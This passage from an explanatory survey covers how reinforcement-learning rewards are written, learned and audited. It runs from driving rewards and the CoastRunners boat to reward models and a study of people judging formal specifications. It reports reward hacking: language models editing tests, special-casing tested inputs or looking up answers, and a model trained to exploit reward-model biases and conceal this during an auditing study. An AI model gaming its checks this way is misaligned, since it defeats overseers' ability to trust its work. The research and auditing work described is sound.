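### Weighted sums, answer checkers and software tests

In robotics and driving, the usual form is a weighted sum of measurements. The 2017 paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA trained a car with

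r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list the units. Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are changes in the share of the car that overlaps the pavement and the other lane. Each term makes sense on its own, but the weights do not. Wrecking the car completely lowers the reward by 0.00002, and driving 0.02 millimetres along the route raises it by the same amount.

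A weighted sum sets a trade-off between each pair of its terms, so five terms imply ten trade-offs and twenty terms imply 190. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about the simplest safety term, a fixed penalty for any collision. The rule is easy to interpret, but the size of the penalty often isn't, because it depends on the size of the other terms.

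A single reward term can also be wrong in a way that is hard to spot. Knox and colleagues consider a term that rewards the proportion of the route covered. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway then gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

For language models, the program usually marks a finished answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the common types: an exact-match check, a unit test, or a score for overlap with a reference answer. For larger software tasks, the program applies the model's changes to a code repository and runs a suite of tests. (A neural network can do the marking instead, and it fails in different ways under training.)

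An answer checker may be only a few lines long and still leave out most of what its designers wanted. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model reason in Prolog, a logic programming language, so that people could inspect the steps. A simple reward based on running the code gave the best accuracy, 89.87%, but the model reasoned in ordinary prose and wrote just enough Prolog to output the result.

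### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them. They developed eight checks, most of which need no training run:

1. Unsafe shaping. The overseer looks for payments for a way of driving instead of an outcome. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly had them, for example for keeping to the middle of the lane or for overtaking, and two more arguably did. Shaping is safe if it provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight closely examined papers with shaping discussed such a guarantee.
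2. Preference order. The overseer picks two trips that people would rank the same way and compares their totals. Knox and colleagues chose a car that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher total.
3. Risk tolerance. The overseer works out how many crashes the reward will trade for successful trips. None of the nine rewards set a standard as high as the estimated record of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, although one of them was for a racing game.
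4. Learnable loopholes. If a trained policy misbehaves repeatedly, the overseer checks whether the reward pays for it. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic cases, perhaps because designers had already tuned them away.
5. Missing attributes. A reward is indifferent to anything it leaves out. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine publications with no term for passenger comfort.
6. Redundant attributes. A collision penalty and a repair bill, for instance, both charge for the same dent.
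7. Trial and error. The overseer asks whether the designers adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well. All eight teams that described their process had done so.
8. Incomplete description. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning. Most of the rewards failed the first three, and simple arithmetic reveals some of the faults. One reward paid about 5 points for every tenth of a second at the ideal speed and deducted 10 for a collision, so about a fifth of a second at that speed was enough to offset a crash.

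The eighth check matters because an outsider who has only the paper often can't perform the second or third check without the missing details.

### Working out the tolerated crash rate

A reward for crossing intersections, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, looks cautious. The car loses 0.01 at every step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side, so a crash costs ten times what a success earns. Steps last 0.2 seconds, and an attempt ends after 20 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and ignore discounting. The totals are then

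success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
staying put: −100 × 0.01 = −1
crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1.

The indifference point is the success probability p at which driving and staying put are worth the same:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835.

Driving therefore earns more reward on average than waiting as long as the car gets across more than 83.5% of the time. The car could crash about once in every six attempts, or once every 0.11 km, and still score as well as it would by waiting.

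The same equation gives the tolerated share of crashes as the gap between success and staying put divided by the gap between success and a crash, here 1.8/10.9. Lowering that share to one in a million would require a penalty of about 1.8 million. An auditor could not tell from the rule's wording that 10 is too small by a factor of 180,000.

The answer also depends on the time limit, which is not in the formula. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections with a blocked view. If the other figures stay the same, the penalty for waiting is 3, and the tolerated share of crashes rises to 3.8/10.9, or about one in three attempts.

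The strictest of the nine rewards has a penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed. It still allows one crash per 1.02 km, which Knox and colleagues put at 2,000 times the crash rate they use for drunk teenage drivers. Their working gives a crash total of −515.71, which mistakenly omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty, although the final figure includes it. The slip shows that even simple arithmetic of this kind needs checking.

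Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low, because a policy crashes often early in training and a high penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. They also suggest stating every term in money, which would make it easier for people outside the project to dispute the values. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

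### What trial and error does to a reward

Designers usually tune a reward by training an agent, watching it, adjusting the reward and starting again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

To study the consequences, the team used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

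The team first tested 5,196 such rewards, training ten agents on each under every setting. The ranking of rewards with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8 (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In a smaller test with 107 rewards, the choice of learning algorithm mattered just as much. One reward produced 232,055 well-fed steps over all of training with one standard algorithm, and 107 such steps with another.

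Next, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that they had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This measure is fairly harsh, since they had been asked for the best single combination, not for a reward that worked with other algorithms.

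Another result matters more for an audit. Of the 30 rewards, 53% were wrong whatever the algorithm, because in some layouts even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing. One participant chose these values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The policy that earns the most reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step, even though the best state has the highest reward and the worst state has the lowest. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that sets off has only a 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty again, and it loses 1 for every step it spends both hungry and thirsty.

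Most participants (83%) had rated how good each state was on its own, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. An overseer who read the four numbers the same way would have approved them. This was a single toy problem with a known measure of success, but it is hard to think of a shorter reward than four numbers.

Trial and error also reveals only the flaws that the trial agents can exploit. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changes abruptly and the true reward drops sharply. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents. If so, the final agent may be the first to cross such a threshold.

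### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and nothing directly for progress. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

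Someone reading only the score rule could have foreseen part of this. The rule has no term for finishing, an omission that the check for missing attributes would have caught. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. Without discounting, shaping rewards of the form that leaves the best policy unchanged, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), sum to zero over any loop that returns to its starting state. Points for targets that reappear do not, so a reader who knew this could have worked out that going in circles might score well.

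Whether circling scores higher than racing depends on where the targets are, how quickly they come back and how tightly the boat can turn, and the rule covers none of these. A reader would have needed to suspect the loophole and then test it in the game. OpenAI's researchers knew the rule and still picked the game for a benchmark of racing ability. They later suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

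### Passing the tests without doing the task

Language models can exploit software tests in a similar way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a set drawn from real software projects, but 2.9% in a set of short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests after being explicitly told not to, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating, in some cases dramatically. Hiding the tests brought it close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original tasks.

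Later models have the same habit. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to training environments that did leak the answer, where the models learned the shortcut.

These two kinds of cheating call for different audits. The fault in an ImpossibleBench task is in the test, and anyone can find it by comparing the test with the instructions. A copied answer, however, can pass correct tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that test-based rewards evaluate only the final state of the repository, so they cannot distinguish a solution the model worked out from one it looked up. To find this loophole by reading, an overseer would have to go through the tests and everything else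 the agent can reach, including the project's history and the file system.

How often such gaps lead to cheating depends on the model as well as on the test. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking by reinforcement learning on these problems. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize reward hacking from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily.

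### Reward code written by language models

Since 2023, language models have also been writing rewards. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced that year, automated the designer's part in the trial and error and set the pattern for later systems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which reimplements 14 methods in a common framework, shows one round of Eureka on a task where a robot must press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions in Python, and all eight passed an initial check. Eureka then trained a policy on each. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best function and sent the language model statistics on how that function's components had behaved during training, and the model wrote a revision.

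Supporters see the format as a safeguard. *GRACE* (2025) uses expert demonstrations to write reward functions in Python code that its developers call "inherently interpretable and verifiable". When it works on several tasks, it builds a library of reusable functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that most generated functions are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, which gives overseers some reassurance that the code will keep a familiar structure as it grows.

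Knox and colleagues were able to write to the designers of a driving reward and ask where its numbers came from. A coefficient chosen by an automated search has no designer's reasoning behind it. The search kept it because a policy trained with it scored well. A library of reward functions also becomes harder to audit as it grows, because changing one shared function alters the reward for every task that uses it, including tasks an overseer has already approved. Even if each Python function is readable, the overseer has to understand how the functions work together.

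The score that guides the search also needs an audit. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports ratings by two of its researchers, who watched recordings of the resulting policies. Of 67 learned policies for simulated humanoid robots, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was at fault. In another simulation, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters are very few, but the scratching robot's failure is clear without more.

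Some newer methods do not have access to the benchmark score. One of them, RDA, has a vision-language model rate images of each policy's behavior, so a neural network selects which readable reward program to keep.

*medR* (2026) tested reward code that several language models wrote for clinical decisions and found consistently poor results. One reward written with GPT-5 did well on sepsis survival but badly on a measure of competence, which suggests that the agent achieved its results through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. The paper promotes a competing method that uses language models in a more constrained way, so its choice of comparison may not be neutral.

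### Locating and repairing a flaw

Defenders of written rewards can grant all this and still reply that code lets people find and fix a flaw. In the CARLA formula, the flaw at the intersection is one coefficient, the 10, and a line of algebra gives its replacement. An overseer can then recompute the same three totals and compare the old and new versions line by line to confirm that nothing else changed. Researchers have begun to automate this kind of work, as in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026).

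The reply works best when the flaw is in the text of the reward, but with software tests the flaw is often somewhere else. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each submitted solution in a separate environment, so that a model could not tamper with the grading by changing its own workspace, and removing later project history that might reveal the answer. It also describes having another model examine the solutions that passed and giving no reward to those it judged to be hacks. This last repair may well be sensible, but it adds a neural network to a reward that used to be pure code.

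Fixing known flaws does not rule out new ones. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but left other shortcuts open. *The Verification Horizon* reports that removing obvious leaks before training was not enough, because policies may discover unanticipated shortcuts as they improve.

Fixing a reward can also disrupt training. Raising the intersection penalty to 1.8 million corrects the tolerated crash rate, but a car that is still learning may respond by staying parked. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once to help the agent learn. The designers can then adjust the second version as needed, while the overseer judges the finished policy by the first.

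## Rewards learned by neural networks

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward by hand. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that most language-model tasks lack the rule-based rewards available in mathematics and coding, and that qualities such as helpfulness are hard to put into a formula. Developers instead train a reward model on people's judgements. The resulting model has no written rules to read, but an overseer can still inspect its training data, the scores it gives to chosen inputs, and the activity inside the network.

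### From comparisons to scores

A reward model for text is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The training method assumes that each response has a hidden score and that only the difference between scores affects the choice. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

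P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

If two draft emails score 3 and 1, the gap is 2, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is e²/(e² + 1) = 7.39/8.39, or about 88%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. It is 0.13 if the person picks the first email and 2.13 if they pick the second. Training changes the network's weights to lower the total loss. Training on a choice of the first email widens the gap, and training on a choice of the second narrows it. The strength of each effect is proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.12 for the first email and 0.88 for the second. If 88 people in 100 pick the first email and 12 pick the second, the effects cancel and the gap stays at 2.

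An auditor can't assume that a score of 3 means the same thing on two prompts, because adding 5 to both responses' scores on only one of those prompts would change no prediction. The gap between two responses' scores measures how consistently people choose one over the other, which may have little to do with how much better it is. The gap will be large if everyone prefers the email without a typo, but close to zero if people split evenly over whether an email is manipulative.

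### The backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied this method to simulated robots and video games. People compared clips of one to two seconds, and a clip's score was the sum of its rewards. The agent kept training on the current reward model while the team collected new comparisons and refitted the model to them. The team assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% in the email example to 84%.

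The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. For comparison, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand:

backroll × (1 + 0.3 height + 0.1 vel_act + 0.05 backslide).

The reward function rewards backward rotation, and gives a larger reward when the robot is high up, driving its joints and sliding backwards. The resulting flip worked, but the researchers considered it a lot less elegant.

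The case for learned rewards rests on examples like this, in which people can recognise good behaviour but struggle to write a rule for it. An overseer can read the handwritten formula in a minute and notice that it has no term for landing. Nobody could tell from the network's weights whether the learned reward favours landing, yet the robot trained on it landed on its foot. This example covers only one behaviour, and the researchers both gave the feedback and judged the results.

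*Preference Transformer* (2023) later reported training a double backflip from 300 comparisons. A reward based only on the current moment failed because it could not track the number of rotations. A neural network holds this count somewhere in its activations, while a reward machine would hold it in its states, where an overseer could see it.

Learned rewards also reproduce the errors of the people whose judgments train them. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for Pong at the start of training, the early clips taught the network only part of the true reward. Some agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless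 rallies.

To fix this, the team kept collecting comparisons throughout training. The reward therefore keeps changing, so an overseer who approves the reward model on the first day has approved a different function from the one in use on the last day.

### Saliency maps and altered inputs

The most direct way to find out what a network responds to is to change its input slightly and see how its score changes. A saliency map shows this sensitivity for every part of an image. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency maps to a reward network for a maze in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block. The network received an image from before each move and one from after. The researchers trained it on the true rewards rather than human judgements to give it the best possible chance of learning the correct reward.

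The map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second picture. This was surprising because the true rule requires the first picture to locate the goal. The team guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. The two rules give the same outputs in training because an agent that reaches the goal covers it up.

Tests with handmade pictures confirmed the guess. The network gave a reward close to 1 when the picture had no goal, close to 0 when it had two goals and the agent stood on one of them, and below 0 when it had many goals. An object that erased every goal block would therefore be a serious loophole.

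The maps could not show how much the wrong rule mattered, because a saliency map shows that a reward has changed but not whether the change is harmful. In a new maze with two goals, the network's outputs were far from the true rewards, but agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the game Seaquest, the network had learned to rely on the score display. Removing the display made the predicted rewards much noisier, but an agent trained on them still performed reasonably well.

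Learned rewards are hard to audit partly because they can include harmless shaping. An overseer can spot a shaping term in a written reward and ignore it, but a network may not keep that term separate from the rest of the reward. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) converted learned rewards into simpler equivalent ones before displaying them, and found that the results were often much easier to understand. This approach still requires a way to display the reward, such as on a map of a maze, and there is no obvious way to display a reward over all possible essays.

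Some researchers avoid the problem by learning the reward as a decision tree or a logical rule, though *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that this can reduce performance. Others fit a readable tree to a trained neural network, but Michaud and colleagues object that the network may have faults that the tree lacks.

### Scoring every one-word answer

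For language models, an overseer can test a small part of the input space completely. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and each model's vocabulary contains roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

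Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One placed "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and slurs and words for violent crimes at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses in the training data.

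They then compared the models' rankings with those from a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.29 between a model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two models. Out of more than 7,000 items, the visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, but these facts are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

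The search also revealed a bias the researchers had not been looking for, in which common words tended to score higher than rare ones. For eight of the ten models, this held even when the question was about the worst thing ever and the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. They think the bias may come from the language model on which the reward model was built.

Exhaustive search is the closest equivalent to checking all 16 cases of the coffee machine, but it quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers. Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for longer answers and found ungrammatical strings that scored highly. This was an early example of adversarial search against reward models. They also caution that their tests do not show how these preferences affect a language model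 trained on the scores.

### Features inside the network

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a network's internal activity. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each pattern of activity from a few building blocks, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept that a person can name.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They also trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features and ranked the features by how much their activity differed between preferred and rejected responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, from 1 to 5, using examples of each. Its ratings exactly matched human ratings for more than 80% of a random sample of 500 features. The team kept 32 features with the top rating.

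The team tested whether these features were meaningful by using them to choose which training data to alter. Reversing the labels on a small number of the comparisons that the features marked as most relevant to safety made a new reward model much worse at safety but barely affected its performance on ordinary chat. Deleting the lowest-ranked comparisons improved safety. The features therefore carry information about what the reward model learned from its data.

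The method is less suited to finding unexpected features, because the rating step deliberately removes those that separate preferred from rejected responses but are unrelated to safety. An auditor looking for a bias towards length or flattery would most want to see those features. The labels can also be puzzling. The top-ranked feature has a contrast score of 0.59, which by the paper's formula means it is more active in preferred responses, but GPT-4o labelled it as harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Either the paper left out a minus sign or the label doesn't fully describe the feature.

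*SparseRM* (2025) examined the ten features that mattered most to preferences about truthfulness in one model and found that four of them concerned whether statements were correct. An overseer would also want an explanation of the other six. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that an overseer can trace each score to a few features, but someone still has to work out what each feature means.

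### Preferences in the training data

An overseer can also study the judgements a network learned from instead of the network itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Findeis and colleagues, who compress a set of comparisons into short written principles and count how many of the human choices each principle reproduces. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in one well-known dataset and 40.8% in another, so people in the second dataset tended to prefer the opposite.

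Principles like this are as readable as any written rule, but a principle that matches 58% of choices leaves 42% unexplained. People may also have no shared preference to recover. Lamparth and colleagues mention a study of mental health advice in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses using the same rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. According to interviews, they differed because their clinical approaches were incompatible.

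An overseer could also read every comparison in the data without finding a bias that the reward model inherited from its underlying language model. Christian and colleagues suspect that the bias towards common words comes from there.

### Accuracy and distance

Developers usually summarise a reward model's fidelity with its held-out accuracy, the share of human choices it predicts correctly on comparisons outside its training data. One model that Shi and colleagues trained scored 94.9% on the safety section of RewardBench, a standard benchmark.

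Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but can change the policy considerably. Language-model training normally includes a penalty for straying from the starting model, and doubling the reward has the same effect as halving that penalty. Accuracy is also measured only on the kinds of responses in the test set. Lamparth and colleagues point to a 2024 study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

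Reward distances compare two reward functions directly. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, works in three steps:

1. Convert each reward to a standard form, so that shaping terms cancel out.
2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of situations and actions.
3. Report the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if the rewards agree up to shaping and scale, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

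The measured distance between the coffee rule without plants and the full rule depends heavily on the chosen distribution. In a simple example, each attempt is a single step, so there is no shaping to remove, and the robot delivers the coffee in 500 of 1,000 attempts. If it breaks a plant in 5 of those deliveries, the correlation between the two rules is 0.99 and the distance is 0.07. If it breaks a plant in 250 of them, the correlation is 0.58 and the distance is 0.46, even though the rules are the same. An overseer who measured the distance on careful robots would conclude that the missing clause hardly mattered.

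STARC, a family of distances between reward functions introduced in 2024, standardises rewards using the environment's own transition probabilities. The distance provably bounds, from above and below, how much true return an agent could lose in the worst case by optimising one reward in place of the other. This guarantee is stronger, but it requires a good model of the environment.

Both methods also need a second reward for comparison. Michaud and colleagues observe that EPIC is useful for benchmarks, where the true reward is available, but that people learn rewards when nobody can write the true one down. An overseer could still measure the distance between two learned rewards, or between a learned reward and a rough written specification, and investigate where they differ.

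### When removing a bias makes things worse

If an audit finds that a reward model overvalues long answers, the obvious repair is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and a widely used open reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and repeated each training run four times.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
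|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the model's answers. The model also became more confident and considerably less accurate, although its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. The researchers call this reward bias substitution: training had exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers, and once the penalty offset that bias, training exploited the bias toward confident ones instead. Cutting caveats makes an answer both shorter and more confident, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. The experiment used one small model and a fairly blunt penalty, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems.

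The paper's main theorem explains why an audit can miss this. It concerns an overseer who can compute anything from a fixed set of test responses, including the original, repaired and true rewards and every feature of interest. In four situations, all these measurements are identical, but the repair has a different effect on the trained policy in each. The measurements include held-out accuracy, EPIC and STARC when the overseer computes them on the fixed set. The four situations differ only in the language model from which training starts.

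A small example in the same mathematical setting shows how this can happen. Let the true reward be quality, and let the proxy be

quality + 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence.

The repair removes the length term. Suppose these three features follow a joint bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) in the starting model's answers, and training maximises the proxy minus a penalty of strength 1 for straying from the starting model. Training then shifts the average of each feature by the sum of the weights times that feature's covariances with quality, length and confidence. Removing the length term therefore changes the average of a feature by −0.5 times its covariance with length. The outcome depends on what tends to accompany length in the starting model:

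| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | success |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | better answers, new bias |
| +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | bias substitution |
| +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | overcorrection |

In the last two rows, longer answers happened to be better, so the push towards length had also been raising quality. A benchmark of stored responses from other models shows none of this.

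The result depends on a mismatch between the test set and the starting model. If the overseer drew test responses from the starting model, it could measure the covariances, which would be enough to answer the question in this example. In practice, strong training can lead a policy to give answers that its starting model almost never gives.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a better audit can separate the four cases. The overseer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired reward, then compares the two policies on the true reward and on features that might serve as substitutes for it. In practice, the overseer must use a stand-in for the true reward, such as factual accuracy, and the audit can only detect a shift to a feature that someone thought to measure. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they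 want to hear), and repeating the test with at least two starting models. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers can replace a full training run.

Current practice falls well short of this. The team reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They then retested one published correction for length on five reward models. It cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on one benchmark, but with one of the reward models, choosing answers by the corrected score lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 3.6 percentage points.

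### The same test for a written proxy

The argument also applies to proxies that are not neural networks. Lamparth and colleagues' framework covers any reward that outputs a number, including verifiable rewards, and the proxy in the example is a weighted sum that fits on one line. An overseer who reads that line knows the whole proxy but still cannot tell which row of the table applies without information about the starting model. A team has the same problem if it closes a loophole in a test suite and checks the new version only on a stored set of solutions.

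An overseer who reads the formula can see that confidence is the other term that training can exploit, and so knows to measure it in a trial run. With a reward model, the overseer has to guess which features to track.

Some written rewards can also be checked without relying on samples. Software can confirm that the robot never receives a reward for delivering coffee after hitting a plant, whatever policy training produces. Such a proof permanently rules out one loophole, but it does not show whether some other change to the reward will improve the robot's behaviour.

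### The auditing game

An overseer who misses a flaw in a reward model before training may still be able to find its effects in the trained policy. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a language model about a set of invented reward-model biases, trained it to exploit some of them, and trained it not to reveal this when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

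Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. All three had access to the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to provoke the behaviour. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not find the objective.

The game's results are encouraging about what auditors can do with full access, but the game may have been easier than a real case. The training data included documents that described the biases in plain language, and a company whose reward model has an unknown bias will have no such documents. Four teams are also too few to show which kind of access mattered most.

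Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, studied the same problem using an open replication based on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a small set of extra weights that are off while the model answers and are then switched on to review the answer. The reviewer can use the model's internal states. It flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that did not. Some reviews correctly named the bias, such as a supposed preference for mentioning the populations of countries.

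Dietz and colleagues compare this with a 0% detection rate for the same model without the extra weights, but that model had been trained to deny everything. An ordinary Llama model that saw only the text of the responses is a fairer comparison. It flagged 46.1% of the exploiting responses and cleared 98.3% of the others, averaging 72%, compared with the reviewer's 96%. Access to the model's internal states may explain much of the difference, although the reviewer had also been trained for the task and the ordinary model had not.

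## How well people predict behaviour from a written specification

An overseer can read a formula, unlike a reward model's weights, but this helps only if the overseer can tell what behaviour the formula allows. Experiments suggest that people often miss gaps like the one in F *coffee* ∧ F *office* ∧ G ¬*plant*, which accepts visits to *coffee* and *office* in either order.

### Judging plans for capture the flag

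Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 adults from a volunteer pool at MIT and from research groups that work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Each participant judged 30 cases. A case consisted of a map of a grid and a specification in STL, the temporal logic for measurements such as distance. The specification restricted the plans that a blue agent could follow in a game of capture the flag. To win, the agent had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

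- the specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins;
- it is invalid, because no plan can meet it;
- it is invalid, because some plan meets it and loses.

This is close to auditing a reward that is 1 when a plan satisfies a formula and 0 otherwise. Training on such a reward could produce any plan that satisfies the formula, so the overseer has to know that every such plan is acceptable.

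Participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would average 50%.

Participants also tended to make the more dangerous mistake of approving a faulty specification. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. The researchers suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who reads the coffee formula this way will picture a robot that fetches the coffee, walks round the plants and enters the office, and will approve the formula because it accepts that trip.

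Unfamiliar symbols do not seem to be the main problem. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. The format did not significantly affect their accuracy, although they tended to prefer the English. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either, but all the specifications were fairly small, with 17 to 49 symbols.

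Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly correlated with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28), and the 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident whether they were right or wrong. An organisation that relies on an expert's sign-off therefore can't use the expert's confidence to decide which specifications need a second reader.

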